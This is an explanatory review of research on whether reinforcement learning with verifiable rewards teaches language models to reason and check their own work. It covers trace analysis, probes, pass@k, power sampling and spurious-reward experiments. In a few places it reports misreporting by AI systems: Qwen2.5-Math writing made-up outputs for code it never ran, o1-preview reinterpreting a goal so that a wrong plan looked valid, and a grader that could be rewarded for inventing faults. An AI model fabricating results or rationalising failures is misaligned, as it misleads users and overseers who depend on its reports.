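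Training to judge, however, did improve solving. The largest model averaged 38.4% across six benchmarks after learning only to judge, and 38.9% after learning to solve. The judge-trained version's answers were about a quarter as long. Learning to judge may also have given the model practice at solving, because it had to judge a bare final answer, and the obvious way to do that is to solve the problem again and compare. The improvement is therefore not clear evidence that better judgement led to better guesses.

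*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares larger sets of Qwen models before and after reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems and rejected fewer correct answers, but they also accepted more wrong ones and gained less from checking their own solutions. They became more useful as judges of models from other families. Possibly, whatever causes a model's remaining mistakes also causes it to accept them when it checks its own solutions.

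A passage in the trace that begins "let me verify" counts as a check only if it catches errors more often than it spoils correct work. Chen and colleagues tested this directly by having GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then having their models continue from there. The model trained to judge recovered much more often than the original model, while the one trained to solve recovered only slightly more often. In this experiment, at least, rewarding correct answers had produced little ability to catch errors along the way.

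An inner signal would be a pattern in the network's activity that differs between right and wrong answers, even when the trace contains no check. Researchers could look for one by training a simple classifier on that activity and testing it on new kinds of problems. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which models partly predicted their own accuracy, but a model could do that by recognising which problems are easy. So the classifier would need to separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem, and do it better after RLVR than before. To show that the model uses the signal, researchers would also have to alter the signal and see whether the model revises its answer.

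*The Future of Facts* compares generating and verifying with recall and recognition in human memory. People often recognise a name they could not recall, and a model might likewise recognise a correct answer as familiar without having checked it. This would give the model an internal signal of correctness, but the signal would come from retrieval and should weaken on problems that look unlike the training text.

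## Whether reasoning models check their own work

Researchers have searched reasoning models for explicit checks in the trace and for an internal signal of correctness. The traces contain many passages that look like checks.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known example comes from *DeepSeek-R1*. An intermediate version of R1-Zero had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared both sides, rearranged and squared again, which gave a fourth-degree equation. Later in the trace it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its approach.

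The published excerpt is weak evidence that the model checked its work. The algebra before the remark is correct, the model repeats its first step afterwards, and DeepSeek left out the final answer and the text between the algebra and the remark. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before reinforcement learning, when tested on 500 questions from the MATH benchmark. R1-Zero wrote such passages more often, but responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

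d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for these moments throughout training. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with DeepSeek's algorithm, using mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. GPT-4o then marked the traces in which a model abandoned one strategy for another. Among more than a million traces, about 6.3% contained such a shift. Shifts did not become more common with training, and they usually went with lower accuracy. To count as a real aha moment, a shift also had to raise the success rate on a problem that the model had failed at every earlier stage. Almost none did.

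The lower accuracy doesn't prove that changing strategy does harm, since a model is more likely to change strategy when it is already doing badly on a problem. The models also learned little. The smallest improved from 31% to 35% in mathematics and solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles, so few new insights could be expected from it. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro also added a cue beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider" and had the models try again. When the models had been uncertain, as measured by how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 percentage points. Reconsidering could evidently help these models, but they had not learned when to do it.

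### Habits that help a model learn

Some base models improve much more than others under the same reinforcement learning. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, traced one such gap to how the models worked before training. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

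Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the traces: verification (checking a result), backtracking (giving up an approach that fails), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before training, Qwen showed more of all four. Its accuracy rose as verification and backtracking became more common.

To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, the group trained Llama on example traces written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before applying reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or surpassed Qwen when the examples included backtracking. When placeholder text of the same length replaced the examples, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so longer traces alone were not enough. Examples that showed the right behaviours but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

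The wrong solutions could have taught Llama to try a combination, compare the result with the target and move on, even though they couldn't have taught it correct solutions. That gave reinforcement learning a useful habit to strengthen. In Countdown, this habit is a search with a check, because anyone who can calculate a result can see whether it equals the target. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting that a result was too high and just tried combinations until one worked, so a count of verification phrases would miss this kind of checking. Most mathematics problems don't state the number that the answer has to match, which makes checking harder, so success in Countdown may not carry over to them.

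### Whether second thoughts change the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight open reasoning models did after they reached an answer. The models had 7 to 685 billion parameters and included an updated version of R1. A language model marked each place in a reasoning trace where an answer to the problem appeared, and human checkers accepted 94% of 426 sampled marks. Kang and colleagues then compared each answer with the one before it.

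After the models reached a first answer, further reasoning left it unchanged more than 90% of the time. It rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, usually in less than 2% of cases. The text after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reconsidered their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, where checks would have been more useful.

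The 2% figure understates how well the models checked their work, because many first answers were already right and needed no correction. If 75% of a model's first answers were right, a gain of three points would mean it had corrected about one in eight of its wrong answers, after subtracting any right answers it changed to wrong ones. The method also doesn't count corrections made before the first answer, such as a fixed algebra mistake. However, early mistakes do seem to persist. According to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), when the first step of a trace pointed to a wrong answer, the final answer was usually wrong too.

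Second thoughts rarely change a model's answer, but models trained on traces full of them do better, and one experiment suggests this is mostly because their first answers improve. Kang and colleagues cut off reasoning traces from R1 and another model after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth answer. They then trained two smaller models on each set, keeping the total amount of text equal. With the other model's traces, training on six answers per trace gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on one, averaged over the two smaller models. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. The researchers suggest that the longer traces show several routes to the same solution.

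### Correct answers after irrelevant traces

It is hard to tell whether a long trace written in ordinary language is valid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Beyond Semantics* by training models from scratch on mazes. A*, a standard search algorithm, explores a maze by listing reachable squares and expanding the most promising one first. The researchers wrote out its operations as a trace, followed by the path it found, and trained networks with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 such examples. A program could then check every operation in the networks' traces.

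They also trained networks on swapped traces, which paired each maze and its correct path with the record of a search through a different maze. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. The table gives the results on new mazes of the same type as in training. A trace counts as valid only if every operation is legal and the trace leads to the path given. The trace percentages cover only correct paths.

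| Type of maze | Traces in training | Correct paths, before → after RL | Valid traces, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Matching | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Corridors without loops | Swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Randomly placed walls | Matching | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

A network trained on the paths without traces solved 10% of the corridor mazes, so the traces helped a great deal, even when they described the wrong maze. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy in all four cases, but the traces' validity rose only slightly in one case and fell by nearly half in another. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They infer that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful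 one.

The swapped traces may have helped because each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it has to produce the path. This alone doesn't explain why Llama gained nothing from placeholder text in the Countdown experiment. The difference may be that the maze networks had half a million correct paths to learn from, while Llama had to find its solutions by trial and error. With enough correct examples, a network may learn to compute the answer internally, whatever it writes in the meantime.

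Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, the position paper that replaced their article on compiling reasoning into retrieval, offer a general account of how an unreadable trace could help. They treat the trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A such that

P(correct answer given T and A) > P(correct answer given T alone)

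Training would teach the model to write text of this kind, which need not be a sound argument or even ordinary language. In related work by the same researchers, R1's long, meandering traces were the best for training smaller models, although people found them the hardest to interpret.

On this view, Gandhi and colleagues are mistaken to infer verification or backtracking from phrases in a trace. Kambhampati and colleagues also dismiss the aha moment because, they argue, writing "aha" only makes the model's context one token longer. But a few added words can change what the model writes next, as the cue to reconsider did in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's experiment. Also, if the helpful text differs from problem to problem, the model has to find the right text for each one, and the account leaves open whether it does so by retrieval or by reasoning.

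### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answer depends on what it writes first. They cut a trace off after k of its T tokens, made the model answer at once and recorded p_k, the probability of the answer that it had given after the full trace. Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), averages the difference between these probabilities and the final one, p_T:

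CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal, such as when the model gives its answer a probability of 90% both before and after writing its working. If the probability starts at 10% and ends at 90%, the divergence at the start is about 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1. The second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), is the share of traces from which another language model reaches the same answer whether or not it sees the question. The software first deletes the stated answer from the trace.

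Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote the trace. A low CIR doesn't completely rule out checking. A check that confirms a correct answer barely changes that answer's probability, even if the same check might have caught a mistake in another case.

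A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The group trained the model again with the same rewards, but made it answer immediately, without a trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained with a trace was about 5 points less accurate on average than the one trained without. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. RLVR had therefore improved some skills that didn't need written working, and the traces for those tasks were largely unnecessary.

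The causal importance of the trace rose on some tasks, including Countdown, where working through combinations is useful. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On eight tasks with scores near zero, accuracy levelled off at about 30% with RLVR alone. When a little training on o3-mini's worked traces came first, using larger sets of up to 512 traces, accuracy reached roughly 50–63%, CIR rose to about 0.4 and SR rose to as much as 0.75. Adding either measure to the reward also made traces more useful and easier to follow, without reducing accuracy. A model can therefore learn to rely on its written working, but rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that it will.

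### Signals of correctness inside the network

Researchers test whether a network's internal activity indicates correctness by training a small classifier, called a probe, on that activity. They usually report the probe's quality as AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct example higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

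In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each answer that appeared in a trace was correct. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH problems. A probe trained on grade-school problems reached 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. A probe could also predict correctness before the answer appeared, with about 65% accuracy a tenth of the way through the working that led to it, compared with 79% at its best.

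The models made poor use of this information. When Zhang and colleagues stopped a trace at the first answer the probe rated highly, they used up to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. A probe on the ordinary version of the Llama model did much worse, which suggests that training on long traces strengthened the signal. But the distilled model learned by copying R1's traces, so the comparison doesn't show whether RLVR has the same effect.

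*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe identified failures with an AUROC of 0.95, while the models' own statements of confidence were uninformative. The result held for nine models of up to 72 billion parameters, including some trained by reinforcement learning. The probe already scored 0.79 after the first step, before any error had appeared in the text. At that point it must have been predicting failure, possibly from the difficulty of the problem, which would not amount to checking an answer.

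Four attempts to correct errors using this signal failed. In one, the researchers copied internal activity from correct traces into wrong ones, which made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero. They conclude that the signal accompanies errors without controlling them. That experiment is weak evidence for this, since such a crude transplant could wreck the output whether or not the model normally uses the signal.

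In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a signal of this kind through RLVR, using 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from successive stages of training. The model's accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3% over these stages. They planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions, for instance by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to tell the corrupted working from the original at a later step that depended on the altered part.

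For this error, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a range small enough to be due to chance. Results for two other types of error were similarly flat. The same method distinguished early versions of the model from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer, but could barely do so during the working. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not its representation of arithmetic errors.

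The claim covers only one small model and one task, and the evidence is weak even there. The model's accuracy improved by only about three points, and the first saved version had already been through 200 training steps. In a follow-up analysis, probes on one layer averaged 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. A constant signal could also mean the model learned to act on it more often. Still, the result fits Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that models trained to solve problems recovered only slightly better from planted mistakes.

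### Unsolvable planning problems

Planning problems with no solution can test whether a model checks its work, without interpreting a trace or training a probe. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, took 100 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and added a condition that made each goal impossible. For example, a goal would be impossible if it required A on B, B on C and C on A. Proving that no plan exists can take a long search, but a model that checked its plan against the goal would at least notice that the plan failed.

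They tested o1-preview, the early version of o1, on versions of the problems with ordinary names and with random names, and counted how often it wrongly called a solvable problem impossible.

| Names | Recognised as unsolvable | Empty plan, no explanation | Full but wrong plan | Solvable problems called unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27% | 19% | 54% | 0% |
| Random | 16% | 5% | 79% | 11.5% |

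Earlier language models had almost never recognised an unsolvable problem, so identifying 27% of them without calling any solvable problem impossible was a real advance. When the names were random, the model called 16% of the unsolvable problems impossible, but also 11.5% of the solvable ones, so its verdict was a poor guide to whether a problem could be solved. GPT-4's self-critique had also failed when the names in Blocksworld were changed.

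*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview gave unsound justifications for some of its wrong plans. In one case, the model counted a condition as met because it had been true at some point during the plan. In another, block A sat on B and B on C, and the model wrote that A was therefore "on top" of C. The researchers had stated the rules in a formal language to exclude such readings. In these cases the model did compare the plan with the goal, but it reinterpreted the goal to match the plan. The tests date from the weeks after o1-preview's release in September 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the paper's percentages don't show what current models can do.

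### Training a model to find its own mistakes

A more direct way to give a model a verifier's judgement is to reward it for judging well. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *DeepSeekMath-V2* because models rewarded for final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. Rewards for final answers also can't be used when the task is to prove something.

They first trained a grading model. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the grader was rewarded more the closer its scores came to theirs. But the grader could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults, so the group trained a second model to judge whether the faults were real and included its score in the reward. As scored by that second model, the average quality of the grader's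 reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The proof-writing model then had to assess each proof after writing it. The quality of the proof made up 76% of the reward and the quality of the assessment 24%. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the model gave it the right score and described its faults accurately, but nothing if the model declared it perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earned 1, so the model could gain much more by repairing a bad proof than by only reporting its faults.

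After this training, the model could use its own judgement to improve its work. On problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, its proofs improved as it repeatedly assessed and revised them. The proofs it rated highest were also much better than average, though DeepSeek's own grading model judged their quality.

For each contest problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, assessed each one 64 times and revised the best over up to 16 rounds. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof. The model could check its own work on unfamiliar problems well enough to improve its final answers, but it learned to do so from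 rewards for judging proofs, which R1-Zero's training did not include.

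## What it means for training to sharpen a model or extend it

A model that solves a new problem after RLVR may have gained an ability, or it may already have been able to solve the problem once in a thousand attempts. Training sharpens a model if it only makes the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce. Training extends a model if it enlarges the capability boundary, which is the set of problems the model can solve at least once within a stated number of attempts. The distinction depends heavily on that number, because a model with any success rate above zero will almost certainly succeed given enough attempts.

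### Success within k attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 0.01 probability of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the probability is 0.0001, the chance is about 2.5%. A test with 256 attempts would usually place the first problem inside the model's boundary and the second outside it, although the model can solve both.

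Researchers usually estimate pass@k by taking n attempts and calculating the share of all possible groups of k that contain a correct one. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. A run of failures never proves that p is zero. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) calculate that after 8,192 failures the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

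A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so it can fall while accuracy on the first attempt rises. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises one rate to 50% but lowers the other to 0.01%. The average chance of solving a problem rises from 1% to 25% with one attempt but falls from 92% to 51% with 256 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern in real models.

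### What ideal training would do

The effect of RLVR is easiest to calculate for an idealised version that can set the probability of every possible output freely. Let q(y) be the base model's probability of output y, π(y) the new probability and r(y) the reward. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, q)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model. KL(π, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/q(y)) over the new model's outputs. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Now define

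π*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. So the ideal new probability of an output is its base probability times exp(reward/β), renormalised.

With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and 1/β = 5, the formula multiplies the weight of every correct output by about 148. If the initial success rate is 1%, correct outputs then have a total weight of 1.48 and wrong ones 0.99, so the success rate rises to 60%.

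| Success rate before | Success rate after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 98% |
| 0.0001% | 0.015% | 0.03% | 3.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is pure sharpening. If the base model produced one correct solution three times as often as another, the trained model does too. Yet in the second row, pass@256 rises from 2.5% to 98%, so anyone testing with 256 attempts would report a new capability.

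### Why "new" needs a threshold

The table's last row matters little in practice, because a language model never gives any text a probability of exactly zero. It turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with an exponential function, which is positive for every finite score. But the sampling software can produce exact zeros. Wu and colleagues, for example, used a common setting that keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and discards the rest.

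A claim that a model "cannot" solve a problem therefore has to mean that it would need too many attempts. Wu and colleagues propose a probability cutoff, such as one in 10,000, and call the correct outputs above it the model's empirical support. The cutoff works badly for single outputs because a trace of 1,000 tokens falls below it even if the model gives every token a probability of 99% (0.99 to the power of 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000). The cutoff makes more sense for the chance of solving the problem by any route, and Wu and colleagues do count solved problems in their experiments.

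The right number of attempts depends on the purpose. With 16 attempts per problem, as in DeepSeek's training, a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts almost never earns a reward. Someone who asks a model a question usually takes the first answer, so for them a rise in the success rate from 0.01% to 60% is a new capability, whatever its origin.

### The theoretical case for sharpening

Wu and colleagues argue that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, a constraint they call an "invisible leash". Training can reward only outputs that the model samples, so a correct solution with zero probability stays at zero. Even with unlimited attempts, the trained model therefore cannot solve a problem that its base model could never solve. Because exact zeros don't occur, they add a second theorem, which limits how probable a very rare output can become in one update. This limit depends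 on β and on how far the model has already moved from its base. With 1/β = 5, the limit exceeds 100% once the KL divergence passes about 0.00002, so it no longer rules anything out. Raising success from 1% to 60% takes a divergence of about 2.1, far above that threshold.

They also claimed that every RLVR update narrows the range of outputs, but a revised version of the paper contains a counterexample. If a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10%, an update that makes the two equally likely widens the range. The revised version also proves that ideal reweighting never lowers pass@k, for any k, because the formula never makes a correct output less likely. So the formula can't explain why a trained model would solve fewer problems than its base model in many attempts, as Wu and colleagues found more often than not.

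Unlike the ideal, real training uses a few samples per problem, stops before reaching the optimum, and changes parameters that all problems share. Because the parameters are shared, progress on easier problems can help the model solve a harder one. This weakens the leash argument, particularly if a model can combine skills that it learned separately. But progress on one problem may also make the model worse at another.

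Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found large departures of this kind in ProRL-1.5B, a small model trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time. According to the formula, two problems with the same success rate before training should have the same rate afterwards. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but the trained model solved one 105 times and the other never. Across the models Yang studied, about 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve became unsolved after training, with the trained model repeating a single wrong answer.

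Yang suggests that training also amplifies whatever the base model already tends to produce. If the model's wrong attempts are spread over many answers, the right answer can come to dominate, but if most of them give the same wrong answer, training may make that answer more likely instead. "Sharpening" can thus mean either raising the probability of correct outputs or raising the probability of outputs that were already likely. These have the same effect only when the likely outputs are correct.

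### Better answers from an untrained model

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested how much the second operation can achieve without training. They raised the base model's probability for each complete output to the fourth power and renormalised, so an output that had been twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable.

This differs from sampling at low temperature, a common setting that applies the power to one token at a time. Suppose one solution begins with step A and has a probability of 40%, while three others begin with step B and have a probability of 20% each. With a power of 4, sampling at low temperature weighs the first steps, 0.4⁴ against 0.6⁴, and picks B 84% of the time. Sampling from the power distribution weighs complete solutions, 0.4⁴ against 3 × 0.2⁴, and picks A 84% of the time. It therefore tends to avoid likely first steps that lead to no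 particularly likely solution.

Nobody can compute this distribution exactly, because that would require adding up the weights of all possible outputs. Karan and Du approximated it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes 192 tokens, then the software picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. The software keeps or rejects the new version according to the base model's probabilities. It repeats both steps, rewriting and deciding, ten times before the model writes the next 192 tokens. The method uses no verifier, but it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

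The table compares the method with RLVR on the MATH training problems. HumanEval contains short programming tasks, and GPQA contains difficult science questions. All figures are the percentage of problems answered correctly, with one final answer per problem.

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
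| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the Qwen model on MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from RLVR, and low temperature alone recovered two thirds. Part of the gain therefore comes from less randomness, and comparing the trained model with a base model at its default setting exaggerates what else the training adds. The Phi results are weaker evidence about RLVR, though they look more dramatic, because that training run barely improved the model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

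The experiment shows that a base model's probabilities already contain information about which solutions are correct, but not that the base model reasons as well as the trained one in a single pass. The sampler searches among alternatives, much as LLM-Modulo does, but uses the model's own probabilities instead of a verifier.

Later work made the method more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster, and matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 comparisons. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the sharpened distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few points where the next token is very uncertain, and so concentrated the rewriting there.

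On harder problems, though, the gains may disappear. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied power sampling to Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Power sampling solved 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature and slightly less than the 11.1% from always taking the most likely token. On 30 problems from 2025, it solved 13.8%, about the same as the 13.3% from always taking the most likely token. Across the AIME problems, the share of outputs without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. The approximation may partly explain these results, since the blocks were more than twice as long as Karan and Du's but each still got only ten rewrites. But the results are also what we would expect if the base model's most likely solutions to hard problems are usually wrong. Sharpening by likelihood can't help in that case, but a verifier can still pick out a rare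 correct solution.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If RLVR mostly brings out what a model can already do, the accuracy of the reward might matter less than expected. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), mainly at the University of Washington, tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the correct answers used in training with worse and worse signals. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

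| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin toss carried no information about the answers, so it can't have taught the model any mathematics. The chosen wrong answers did carry some information, because the model often gave them. Many were close to the correct ones, and a mostly correct solution could have earned the reward.

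Much of the improvement came from a habit that Qwen2.5-Math already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and made up the output because it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, to 64.4%, without any training.

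With correct rewards, the model's use of code also rose at first but later declined, while its accuracy in ordinary language improved. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that correct rewards taught the model something more. They also found that the model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, but stopped writing code when they retold them as different stories. This dependence on wording fits the idea of approximate retrieval, even though the model was evidently not just repeating stored answers.

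The effect mostly did not appear in other model families. OLMo2 and Llama improved little or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards, and models that wrote bad code did worse when prompted to write more code. Researchers had tested many new training methods mainly on Qwen models, so some of those methods may have worked because of traits particular to Qwen.

Researchers still dispute why random rewards should favour any habit. Shao and colleagues point to the cap on how much one update can change a token's probability. If the cap is 20% of the current probability, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while one at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. Random rewards may therefore push the model towards what it already does. When the group removed the cap, the reliable gain disappeared, though some runs still improved or declined by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues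 that this bias is too small to explain the gains, and that random rewards do less harm to strong models because fewer of their attempts are wrong.

### Contaminated benchmarks

A high score may also partly reflect memory if the benchmark is contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions appear in the model's training text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the strange gains to contamination in the Qwen2.5 models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

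The AIME results support the same conclusion. On the 2024 problems, random and wrong rewards each raised accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 15 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the models' training text was collected, rewards other than the correct ones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Contamination weakens evidence on both sides. It can make RLVR look as if it teaches reasoning when it only helps a model recall solutions. It can also make sharpening look more powerful than it is, because a base model gives memorised solutions a high probability. Karan and Du's best result in mathematics comes from the same model and benchmark. Their gains in programming and with Phi suggest that contamination isn't the whole explanation, but we can't tell from the MATH-500 figures alone how much a base model can reason.

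Contamination doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during pretraining and trained them on newly generated word problems. The earliest versions hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later ones learned from correct rewards but little from random ones. Versions saved after the developers had begun a further stage of pretraining on selected, task-focused text also made large gains in some runs with random rewards.

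In one comparison, the group trained two versions on the same outputs with the same random rewards. The version from just before this further stage gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs, and the version from just after the stage began gained 4.5. The later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average is the better guide to what random rewards do, because picking the best run requires knowing the right answers, which is the information random rewards were supposed to remove.

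The same study also suggests that a base model's success rate is an unreliable measure of its potential. Two versions of OLMo-2 each solved 3.5% of the problems before this training. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other.

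## What repeated sampling shows about the limits of trained models

If RLVR only sharpens a model, the base model should catch up with the trained one once both get enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues, mainly at Tsinghua University, tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR in three fields:

| Field | Models before RLVR | Tests |
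|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Six sets, from grade-school word problems to the 2024 AIME |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens in the mathematics tests. The researchers sampled 128 attempts at each problem in most of the mathematics sets, and 1,024 at each problem in the AIME and one other contest.

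### Curves that cross

With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher than the base models. The base models' scores rose faster with more attempts and passed those of the trained models after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than the trained model at 128 attempts.

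Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and, as training progressed, tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
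| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

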